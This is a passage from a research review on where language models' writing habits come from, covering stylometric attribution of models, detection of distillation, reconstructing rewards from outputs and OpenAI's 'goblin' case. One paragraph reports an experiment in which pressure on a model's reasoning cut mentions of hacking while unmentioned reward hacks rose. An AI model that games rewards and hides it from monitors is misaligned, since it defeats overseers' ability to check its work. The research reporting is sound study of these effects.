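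The team's explanation is that length and confidence both raise the reward model's score, so when longer answers no longer score higher, training makes answers more confident instead. Short answers therefore don't prove that a model's training lacked a length bias, because the developer may have suppressed it. The experiment tested one small model with very strong penalties, and a milder correction might not have this side effect.

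### Does the style come from post-training at all?

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that it mostly doesn't. The study used exact matching to search for 24 features, including punctuation marks, list markers, headings and phrases such as "in conclusion". Thirteen models each wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 prompts for expository essays on subjects such as remote work. Mahapatra then divided each feature's frequency in these texts by its frequency in 100,000 documents from a pretraining corpus.

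This ratio mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. A person answering the same prompts would also use "in conclusion" more often than the average document does, because most web pages aren't essays about remote work. Mahapatra calls this context shift. Measuring it would take human essays on the same 15 topics, which the study doesn't have.

The largest ratios also depend on the choice of corpus. Headings were about 2,100 times as frequent in the output of OLMo 2 1B Instruct as in its baseline corpus, Dolma (209,675% of the baseline). They made up 0.000042% of tokens in Dolma, or about 13 headings in a sample of 30 million tokens, compared with 0.034% in the Pile, the baseline for most of the other models. Against the Pile, the same OLMo output would have a ratio of 2.6. This one result accounts for about 96% of the average increase in headings that the paper reports for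 all 13 models. The average for the other twelve is about eight times the baseline.

Mahapatra finds that models use em dashes at 18% of the baseline rate on average. GPT-4o mini has the highest ratio, at 129%, or about 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. *The Last Fingerprint* reports 4.16 per 1,000 words for the same model with no format instruction. Both studies asked for essays, so a gap this wide suggests that they counted em dashes differently.

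The claim that post-training isn't responsible rests on four pairs of models. The table gives the average ratio across the features:

| Pair | Base | Instruct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

Mahapatra concludes from the high p-values that post-training makes no difference. But the average rose in three of the four pairs, and a test that can't detect a thirteenfold increase isn't sensitive enough to show that nothing changed. A few extreme ratios dominate each average, and headings contribute 87 of the 104.6 for OLMo Instruct. The Mistral pair also compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the Instruct model, so it isn't a true before-and-after comparison.

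The study provides some evidence that part of the style predates post-training. The Llama 3.1 8B base model had the highest ratio for "delve into", at 178 times the baseline. Essay prompts may bring out the phrase without further training, or the pretraining data may have included text from other models.

The title says that training objectives matter more than scale, but only one experiment changes the objective. Mahapatra trained four copies of a 410-million-parameter model from scratch, three of them with a reward for keeping the next-token distribution spread out. He recommends the strongest setting, which brought the average ratio to 0.78, where 1 would match the corpus. But "robust" was still 4.6 times too common, and several phrases never appeared. The model also became very bad at predicting text. Its perplexity was 787, about as uncertain as choosing among 787 equally likely tokens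 each time, compared with 48 without the reward. The weakest setting gave an average ratio of 0.96, closer to the corpus, with a perplexity of 54.

This experiment isolates a change in the pretraining objective, but none of the four models went through SFT, preference training or RLVR, so the results can't show whether those stages cause the style of chat assistants. The comparison with scale is confounded, because the 13 existing models differ in data and post-training as well as size.

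## Identifying a model or its teacher from text

A single habit, such as heavy use of em dashes, rarely identifies a model, because other models share it and one line in the prompt can suppress it. A classifier can combine thousands of habits that are each weak evidence. Researchers have used such classifiers to work out which model wrote a text and, less reliably, which other model's outputs that model was trained on.

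### The attribution task

Researchers give the same prompts to several models, label each answer with its source and train a classifier on most of the answers. They then test it on answers to prompts it hasn't seen. The prompts have to match across models because the classifier could otherwise succeed by recognising the topic, for example if one model answered questions about cooking and another about law.

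A classifier's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with chance, which is 1 divided by the number of candidate models if each contributes equally many texts. An accuracy of 60% is far above chance with four candidates (25%) but only slightly above it with two (50%). Most classifiers must also pick one of the candidates, even when the text comes from some other model.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 texts from each model, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They fine-tuned a neural network that turns text into embeddings so that it predicted the source:

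| Models to tell apart | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 20% | 97.1% |
| Post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | 25% | 96.3% |
| Base versions of the same four | 25% | 87.3% |
| Post-trained Qwen2.5 at four sizes | 25% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base and post-trained | 50% | 96.8% |

The classifiers also worked on new kinds of prompts. With the four post-trained open models, a classifier trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another was right 88% to 99% of the time.

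Sampling settings were much harder to detect. When the texts came from one Llama model sampled in two different ways, the classifier identified the method correctly at most 59.6% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that attribution is sensitive to prompts and sampling settings. These findings are compatible because settings that are hard to recognise could still lower the accuracy of a classifier trained on text sampled differently.

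### Are post-trained models easier to recognise?

The drop in accuracy from 96.3% for post-trained models to 87.3% for base models suggests that post-training makes models easier to tell apart. But the tasks also differed, since the post-trained models answered chat prompts and the base models continued web pages. Most of the drop comes from one pair, Llama and Qwen. The classifier told their post-trained versions apart with 97.8% accuracy and their base versions with 81.7%. For each of the other five pairs, accuracy on the base and post-trained versions differed by less than two percentage points.

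Post-trained and base models differ more clearly in which features identify them. When Sun and colleagues kept only the headings, lists, bold type and other markdown, and replaced the words with a placeholder, accuracy was 77.7% for the post-trained models and 38.5% for the base models. Layout therefore identifies post-trained models fairly well but base models hardly at all, partly because base models mostly write plain text. Removing the punctuation and shuffling the words left accuracy at 88.9% for the post-trained models and 68.3% for the base models, so word choice identifies models in both groups even without grammar.

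The first token of a reply alone gave about 50% accuracy among the post-trained models. This fits the earlier finding that post-training reduces variety most in the first few tokens. A model that nearly always opens with the same word is easy to recognise if the other models open with different words.

In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) found that chat models used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech in proportions slightly closer to those in human text than base models did, but their classifiers detected the chat models more easily. A model's text can be closer to human text on average and still be easier to recognise, because a classifier needs only a few consistent differences.

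### What survives editing

Sun and colleagues tried to remove the obvious clues, first by changing the prompts for the four post-trained open models. Asking for plain text reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4%, and asking for one paragraph of at most 100 words reduced it to 93.0%. They then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the original answers. Accuracy was 92.2% on paraphrases, 92.7% on Chinese translations and 57.5% on one-paragraph summaries.

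They conclude that meaning identifies a model more than its exact words do, but the experiment doesn't quite show this. A paraphrase can keep many of the original words, along with the order of the points and the amount of detail. The classifier was also trained on texts rewritten in the same way, so it could learn whichever traces survived. Someone investigating a suspicious document usually doesn't know how it was edited, so they usually can't train a classifier on text edited the same way.

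Attribution was less accurate in a more recent study with more candidates and far fewer texts. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, compared models from eight families on 799 prompts, so chance was 12.5%. A simple classifier that combined word choice, grammar, layout and embeddings reached these accuracies:

| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% |
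| Original without its opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation | 67.0% |
| Full paraphrase | 71.9% |
| Full paraphrase, stripped in the same way | 55.9% |

Accuracy also depends on the length of the text. With only 50 words of the stripped paraphrases, it was about 22% when the words came from the beginning or middle of an answer and 27% when they came from the end.

The type of request had an even larger effect. On unedited answers to a new set of prompts, the classifier was right about 95% of the time for arguments and advice, but only 36% for rewriting a given text and 39% for combining sources. In the latter two tasks, the user supplies much of the content and wording, which leaves the model fewer choices. Accuracy on open-ended prompts is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on documents that people wrote and a model polished.

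### Identical data, different fingerprints

Models from different companies learn from different data, which could explain why their texts differ. To test how much texts still differ when the training data is the same, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained their own models on the same 100 billion tokens. Each model then continued the openings of a million web pages, without any post-training.

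They varied one thing at a time. The random seed sets both the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data. The learning rate controls the size of each update, and weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero. Every comparison used three models, so chance was 33.3%. One classifier saw only how often each word or piece of a word occurred, and the other read the text in order:

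| What differed | Accuracy from word frequencies | Accuracy from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Random seed | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Weight decay | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Starting parameters only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

These effects are small compared with the 85.0% accuracy that the same method achieved on six public base models, where chance was 16.7%. Most of what identifies a public model therefore probably comes from its data and design. In longer runs of up to a trillion tokens, models that differed only in starting parameters or data order also became harder to tell apart as training went on.

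A classifier with 40% accuracy on single texts can still identify a model from many texts. Suppose it chooses among three models, naming the right one 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. Over 1,000 independent texts, the right model would get about 400 votes and the others about 300 each. A lead of 100 is almost four standard deviations, so the model with the most votes would almost always be the right one.

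SFT left similar traces. Suzuki and colleagues used the same method to fine-tune three copies of one base model on the same instruction data in different orders. The classifier that read the text identified the correct copy 40.3% of the time.

Identifying a model is different from identifying its training method. If a classifier perfectly separates one model trained with SFT from another trained with DPO, it might have learned an effect of DPO, or a difference in data, size or even data order. Similarly, Sun's 96.8% result for the two versions of Qwen doesn't show that the classifier would recognise post-training in a Llama model. Testing whether a classifier can identify a method would require several models per method, with some of the models kept out of the classifier's training entirely.

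### High reward as a clue

One early detector relied on a trait that preference training should produce in any model. RLHF shifts probability towards answers with high rewards, so a trained model's text should score highly on reward models, whereas people don't write to maximise reward scores.

In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) used an existing reward model of 500 million parameters to score human and AI texts written for the same tasks. Texts by GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus tended to score higher than the human texts. The gap was larger for essays and stories than for biomedical writing.

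The detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random machine text higher than a random human one, was 0.928 for stories by GPT-4 but averaged only 0.790 over news, biomedical text and stories. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it caught 16.7% of GPT-4's, so the score was useful evidence but too weak to justify accusing anyone.

The reward model was then trained further to score machine text above human text, and to give intermediate scores to human texts that a language model had partly rewritten. The average AUROC rose to 0.979, and the detector caught 77.0% of GPT-4's texts at the same false-alarm rate. After this training, the score measures resemblance to machine text as well as what people prefer, so the weaker result from the original reward model is better evidence about preference training.

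The finished detector also detected text from a version of OLMo 7B trained only with SFT, with AUROCs between 0.941 and 0.992, so a high score doesn't prove that a model went through RLHF either. Lee and colleagues suggest that SFT examples already reflect what people like. The detector was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it may simply recognise an assistant's usual style.

*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) describes a detection method that doesn't need a separate reward model. The method compares a text's probability under the post-trained and base versions of an open model, because the formula for the RLHF optimum links the ratio of the two probabilities to the reward. A text gets a high score if post-training made it much more likely, and this counts as evidence that a language model wrote it.

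The newest general-purpose models can detect machine text without being trained as detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a person or an AI had written each document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector whose developer employs one of the paper's co-authors, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. In their explanations, the models cited habits such as hedged claims and explicitly stated morals, so detection no longer depends on a reward score.

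### Naming the developer

Desai and colleagues also asked five models to name the developer and exact model behind a text, without a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. The table shows how often four of the five named the right developer:

| Model making the guess | Texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Texts from the other eight developers |
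|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |

Naming the exact version was much harder. Fable 5.2 named the correct version for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same developer. This suggests that the guesses depend on how much of a model's writing, or discussion of it, was public when the guessing model was trained.

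Some mistaken attributions may indicate which model was the teacher. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Yet Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that Chinese developers trained models on Claude's outputs.

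A wrong guess can also mean that the guessing model didn't recognise the writer and fell back on a familiar name. The team found this the likelier reason for most open models mistaken for Claude, because the guessing models' explanations mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions, as all three guessing models noted the same dry wit in texts by these two models as in Claude's. They noted it far less often in texts by earlier Kimi and GLM models, and a separate statistical analysis of style found the same shift.

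This is good evidence that the two models came to write more like Claude, but weaker evidence of how that happened, since two models can also become similar by learning from the same third source. Trained classifiers have this problem too. When Sun's team left Grok-2 out of the candidates, their classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok-2's texts to ChatGPT, but it could only assign them to one of the remaining models.

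The cause matters outside research because, as Desai and colleagues recount, Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of distilling Claude, and the US government has made similar accusations involving GPT-5 in an advisory.

### From student to teacher

Controlled experiments show that distillation passes on a model's habits. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama and Gemma base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. Their classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart then fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and the classifier told these apart with 98.9% accuracy.

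A distilled student's text still differs from its teacher's. Modarres and colleagues could tell the two apart 75% of the time for a Llama pair, 78% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. Identifying the teacher therefore means separating the traits the student inherited from those it already had.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify a model's teacher from text alone. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on summaries, answers and instructions produced by five larger models. Choosing the teacher whose texts most resembled the student's worked hardly better than guessing, with AUROCs of about 0.49 to 0.53 for measures based on shared words and on embeddings. In one test, the true teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the student's word choice was closer to that of two other candidates. Choosing the candidate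 that assigned the student's text the highest probability was also unreliable.

Patterns of grammar worked better. These were the 50 most common sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun, verb ("The old house collapsed"). A classifier trained to recognise the teachers from these patterns was 51% to 71% accurate on the students' texts across seven datasets, compared with 20% for chance.

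Vocabulary contains some information about the teacher. In the paper's main table, a classifier trained on runs of one to four words averaged 54% accuracy, only slightly below the 60% for grammar, and it did marginally better than grammar on instruction following. The method that failed was the direct similarity score, which gives equal weight to inherited habits and to words that any model would use for the topic. The size of grammar's advantage is uncertain because the paper's text and table give different accuracies for several datasets.

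### Measuring the change in a student

A student's earlier version offers a way to separate old habits from new ones. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect texts from each candidate teacher and measure how well the student and its earlier version predict them. For a text y, the score is

loss of the earlier version on y − loss of the student on y

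where the loss is the average of −log p per token. Suppose the loss on teacher A's text falls from 1.2 to 0.9 during training, while the loss on teacher B's falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The student still finds B's text easier to predict, so a method that looks only at the student would choose B. The new method chooses A, because A's text gained 0.3 and B's only 0.1.

To test the method, the researchers distilled three teachers (GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) into four small models, using two sets of mostly mathematical prompts. They kept the 19 of the 24 students that had improved at maths. The teacher texts used in the test answered different prompts from those used in training. They included Gemma 3 27B as a fourth candidate teacher, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

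The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. The student's own loss alone identified the teacher for two of the seven Llama students and none of the others. The method's p-values ranged from 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹, where the right teacher came first on all 200 test questions, to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷¹, where it came first on 170. In a separate experiment, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

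These p-values only rule out a random ranking of the candidates. They don't show that distillation took place, because a student could consistently favour one candidate for another reason. The researchers therefore ran a harder test in which the true teacher might not be on the list. They accused a candidate only if its lead over the runner-up was significantly larger than a threshold, on both sets of prompts. They set the threshold using other students and then checked what happened after removing the true teacher:

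| True teacher | Students | Teacher identified from the list | Distillation detected | Wrong accusations, teacher new to the calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The method flagged no innocent candidates when the calibration included other students of the same teacher. Without those students, it flagged an innocent candidate in five of 19 cases. This is a serious weakness in a real dispute, where investigators may have no confirmed students of the suspected teacher.

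The method also correctly picked DeepSeek R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models, but only when it had R1's written reasoning. With R1's final answers alone, it identified the teacher of none of them. Many companies hide the full reasoning of their commercial models, so the method may miss the teachers they most want to protect. It was also less reliable when the teacher had been given unusual instructions. When Llama had answered in a specialised format, the method identified it as the teacher of only two of four students, or three when some of the student's own answers were added to the prompt.

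Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to models whose training is disputed or undisclosed. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the best match was DeepSeek R1, which came out between QwQ's preview and final releases. For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The researchers call these results preliminary because the candidate models may have learned from one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study. A larger problem with the R1 result is that R1 was compared with a much older and smaller DeepSeek model, so the score reflects every change between the two.

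### When only text is available

This method needs the student's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version, which an outsider rarely has for a commercial model. In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this requirement by training small imitations of both the teacher and the student on their text. The imitations are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. If the two imitations use their subnetworks in similar ways, the researchers treat this as evidence of distillation.

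In nine pairs of student models, each with one distilled from DeepSeek R1 and one trained without it, the method picked the distilled student every time. Random guessing would get all nine right once in 512 attempts on average. But each pair was guaranteed to contain exactly one distilled student, which makes the task much easier than judging a single model. Li and colleagues warn that comparing outputs directly produces many false positives, because models trained on similar data behave alike.

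A developer worried about distillation can instead mark its model's outputs before anyone copies them. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) proposes a method in which the teacher favours tokens chosen to leave a detectable trace in any model that trains on them. The paper reports stronger detection than earlier methods with little loss of quality, even when the student's architecture is unknown. The method can't settle disputes about models that learned from unmarked text.

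## What outputs reveal about the training objective

A model's text can sometimes identify its teacher, and it might also show what its developer rewarded. In an ideal case, training that maximises a reward under a KL penalty changes each answer's probability by an amount that depends on its reward, so anyone who knows the probabilities before and after training can infer the reward. Real training departs from this case in several ways, and many patterns in a model's text have causes other than a reward.

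### Working backwards to the reward

The derivation of the optimum in an earlier section already contained the necessary formula:

r(y) = b log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + b log Z

As before, b is the weight of the KL penalty, and π* and π_ref are the trained and reference models' probabilities. The constant Z cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = b × (log [π*(y₁) / π_ref(y₁)] − log [π*(y₂) / π_ref(y₂)])

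Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a list and a paragraph:

| Answer | Reference model | Trained model | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 10% | 40% | 4 | 1.39 |
| Paragraph | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | −0.41 |

The logarithms differ by 1.79, so the list's reward was 1.79b higher than the paragraph's. The trained model still writes the paragraph more often, so its output alone would suggest that the paragraph had the higher reward.

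Someone without access to the probabilities could estimate them by counting sampled answers. Training multiplied the odds of a list by 6 in this example, and 1,000 samples from each model would give a 95% interval of about 4.7 to 7.6. But long answers almost never recur word for word, so a researcher has to count groups, such as all answers that contain a list. The calculation then gives a kind of average reward for the group, weighted towards its best answers. This average also includes the effect of anything else those answers have in common. If answers with lists tend to be more accurate, the estimated reward for lists includes the reward for accuracy.

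### What the calculation can't recover

The formula gives the reward only as a multiple of b, which outsiders rarely know. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same shift from 10% to 40% could reflect very different opinions among raters:

| Penalty weight b | Reward gap | Raters who prefer the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 50.4% |

Rewards for different prompts aren't comparable either, because each prompt has its own Z. Suppose a reward model gives a list 0.9 and a paragraph 0.7 on one prompt, and 0.3 and 0.1 on another. The gap is 0.2 both times, so training has the same effect on the odds of a list over a paragraph, and the outputs don't show that the first prompt earned higher rewards.

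Calculating the reward from a model's outputs requires the reference model. GPT-4o tends to answer 42 when asked for a random number. This could be because the reward favoured 42, or because the reference model already gave that answer just as often and the reward didn't favour it.

Most assistants have also been through several stages. Take a model that had SFT, then preference training with reward r₁ and penalty weight b₁, then reinforcement learning with r₂ and b₂. If both reward stages reached their optimum and each used the previous stage's model as its reference, then

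log [π_final(y) / π_base(y)] = log [π_SFT(y) / π_base(y)] + r₁(y)/b₁ + r₂(y)/b₂ + constant

Comparing the finished model with its base version gives only the total. The first term on the right comes from the example answers and isn't a reward. Checkpoints from each stage make it possible to separate the terms.

The formula also fails if training does not end at the optimum. Sinha and colleagues showed that the probabilities of equally rewarded answers can diverge during training. If two correct answers start at odds of 3 to 1 and end at 9 to 1, the formula gives a reward gap of b log 3, although the true gap is zero.

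### Reconstructing rewards from trained models

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and robotics researchers used it long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), an early application to RLHF, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues trained two small Pythia models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward model to score non-toxic sentences above toxic ones by a margin, and tested it on 500 labelled sentences, half of them toxic. The new reward model classified 84.2% correctly for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 88.5% for the 410-million-parameter one. When the original RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

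These accuracies are weaker evidence about hidden rewards than they appear. The researchers had already sorted the training sentences into toxic and non-toxic, so the method recovered a preference they knew about and might not have discovered an unexpected one. RLHF had also barely changed the larger model, reducing the probability of toxic output on one benchmark from 23.7% to 22.2%, yet the reward recovered from that model was more accurate. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from the labels and the larger model's better representation of text rather than from the change in behaviour.

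The experiment illustrates that many different rewards can fit the same evidence. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the reward model during fitting and show eight that classified sentences about equally well. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, while others mainly gave harmless sentences large bonuses. A reconstructed reward can also work for training without matching the original. When the team used one to train the smaller model again, the probability of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward.

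*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, accounts for this ambiguity by estimating a range of plausible rewards. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in a text's embedding. The method starts with a broad probability distribution over the weights and updates it with pairs of answers, one from the trained model and one from the earlier version. If the resulting range is wide, the outputs aren't enough to determine what the training favoured. But more data will usually narrow the range even if no weighted sum of those numbers matches the true reward, so a narrow range is convincing only if the assumed form is right. Bou and colleagues therefore add other checks, such as inserting irrelevant keywords into prompts, which should make a sound reward model less certain.

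*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs only samples. For each prompt, it mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the earlier version, and trains a network to give the trained model's answer the highest score. The best possible score is log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] plus a constant that depends on the prompt. By the inverse formula, this equals the reward divided by b, up to a constant that depends on the prompt.

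The reconstructed scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in every configuration. Correlation ignores scale, so the team did not need to know b to get this result. Models trained on the reconstructed reward won close to half of their comparisons with the original RLHF models. When the reward favoured long answers or excessive refusals, the method could identify the text features responsible, but it needed a small set of answers already known to exploit the reward. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards could produce the same model, and aim for one that explains the change in behaviour.

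All three studies had a known reward to check their results against and the model from before the reward training. Neither is normally available for a commercial assistant.

### Three explanations for the same habit

Even a perfect reconstruction would describe only the reward that best accounts for a change. The change itself may have come from somewhere else. A habit that appears after post-training could reflect a preference that the reward favoured, the example answers used in SFT, or a side effect of the optimisation. Each explanation makes different predictions:

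| Explanation | What researchers should find | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded preference | Answers with the habit score higher than similar answers without it, and the habit grows during preference training or reinforcement learning | Remove or reverse the reward and retrain |
| Example answers | The habit is common in the SFT data and appears after SFT | Retrain on different examples |
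| Side effect of optimisation | The habit grows even though it earns no extra reward, and may differ between runs | Repeat the run with another random seed or algorithm |

When training rewards only correct answers, as in basic RLVR, a sharper test is possible because the optimum keeps correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. A word that is more common in correct answers to a problem than in incorrect ones can therefore rise at most to its frequency among the reference model's correct answers.

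For example, the reference model might use "wait" in 20% of its answers to a problem. If 60% of those answers are correct, compared with 50% of the others, then 12% of all answers are correct and contain the word, while 40% are correct without it. The ceiling is the share of correct answers that contain the word, which is 12/52, or 23%. If the trained model uses "wait" in 60% of its answers, the reward for correctness can't account for most of the rise. Drift, chance or another reward must have contributed. The test needs only samples from the reference model and a way to check whether they are correct.

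A smaller rise may come from the strategies a model uses. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies it had already seen in pretraining. A strategy's usual wording would then spread along with it, even if the wording didn't help solve the problem. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could eventually replace some of the guesswork.

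Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* directly compares the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, with those of the training that follows it. The researchers applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models on tests of refusals, unsafe answers, cheating on a programming task and behaviour in ethical dilemmas. The SFT-only models behaved much like the production models. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that the finding may not apply to other model families or later versions of Gemini.

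This is good evidence that later training isn't needed to produce those behaviours in Gemini. They could still have originally come from a reward, because the SFT examples could include answers from an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning. The tests measured safety behaviour, so the result may not extend to vocabulary or punctuation.

Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that filtering out SFT answers with an unwanted property often works surprisingly poorly. This makes the proposed test of removing the Elias stories from the training data less decisive. If Elias still appeared in outputs afterward, the stories could still have contributed, since other examples might teach the same habit less visibly.

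### How a reward produced goblins

The clearest public case of a verbal habit traced to a reward comes from OpenAI, which had access to its own training records. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger in GPT-5.4.

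Mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. The model was instructed to use playful language for this personality, which explains part of the difference.

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The topic is unlikely to explain the difference because the answers were to the same task, but the answers with these words may also have been more playful in other ways.

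The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without the instructions, probably because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. The inverse formula treats each prompt separately, so anyone applying it to ordinary prompts would wrongly infer that goblins were rewarded there.

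The reward probably also spread the habit through SFT data. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a rewarded habit appears in a model's answers, and some of those answers become SFT examples that reinforce the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. A researcher who looked only at GPT-5.5 might reasonably blame its SFT examples, and would miss the reward that probably led to them.

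OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It hasn't published a comparison of otherwise identical runs with and without the reward, so the evidence that the reward was the cause is strong but not experimental. The account gives the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creature words, but not how strongly it favoured them.

Training can also suppress a way of talking without changing the behaviour behind it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run. In that run, training pressure on the model's written reasoning reduced hacking-related terms by 61%, while the share of reward hacks (ways of gaming the grading) that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

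### Predicting habits from preference data

OpenAI's investigators started with a habit and searched for its cause. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict a model's habits from its preference data before training. They applied the SFT and DPO stages of Dolci, the post-training data for Olmo 3, to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as refusal or bold type. The team grouped related features and measured how much more often each group was active in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They predicted that concepts favoured in the data would become more common after DPO.

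The prediction rests on the formula for the optimum. If the reward combines separate scores for different concepts, then

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + (1/b) Σ log cᵢ(y) + constant

where cᵢ(y) measures how strongly the answer expresses concept i. Each concept then has its own effect on the trained model, provided that the concepts are independent of each other.

To test the predictions, the team sampled answers from the model before and after DPO. Predictions about concepts across broad areas of the data explained about 90% of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt, such as how the model would respond to speculative physics questions, explained 58%. Many of those prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, so the model had few examples to learn from. Because the test prompts came from Dolci, the result is better evidence that the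 model learns patterns in the DPO data than that those patterns carry over to unfamiliar prompts.

A developer would be unlikely to want some of the predicted habits. In part of the data, the preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did refuse fewer harmful requests than the SFT version. Reconstructing the reward from this model might correctly show that training favoured compliance, but it would not show that anyone intended this, because a "preference" in Olmo 3's data can be any difference between a larger model and a smaller one.

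Models don't learn formatting features independently of one another. Bhalla and colleagues targeted bold type, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables one at a time, trying to stop the model from learning each. Most of their methods also reduced features they weren't targeting. The features evidently share some causes, so a rise in em dashes doesn't show that the training favoured em dashes in particular. The model may have learned to use more formatting in general.

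The team also planted chosen traits in the training data by rewriting the answers to 5% of the SFT prompts and creating new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts. In one version, the trait was bringing up goblins, and the resulting model discussed them in half of its answers on a set of standard tests. Using that rate to estimate the share of goblin examples in the training data would overstate it by a factor of ten.

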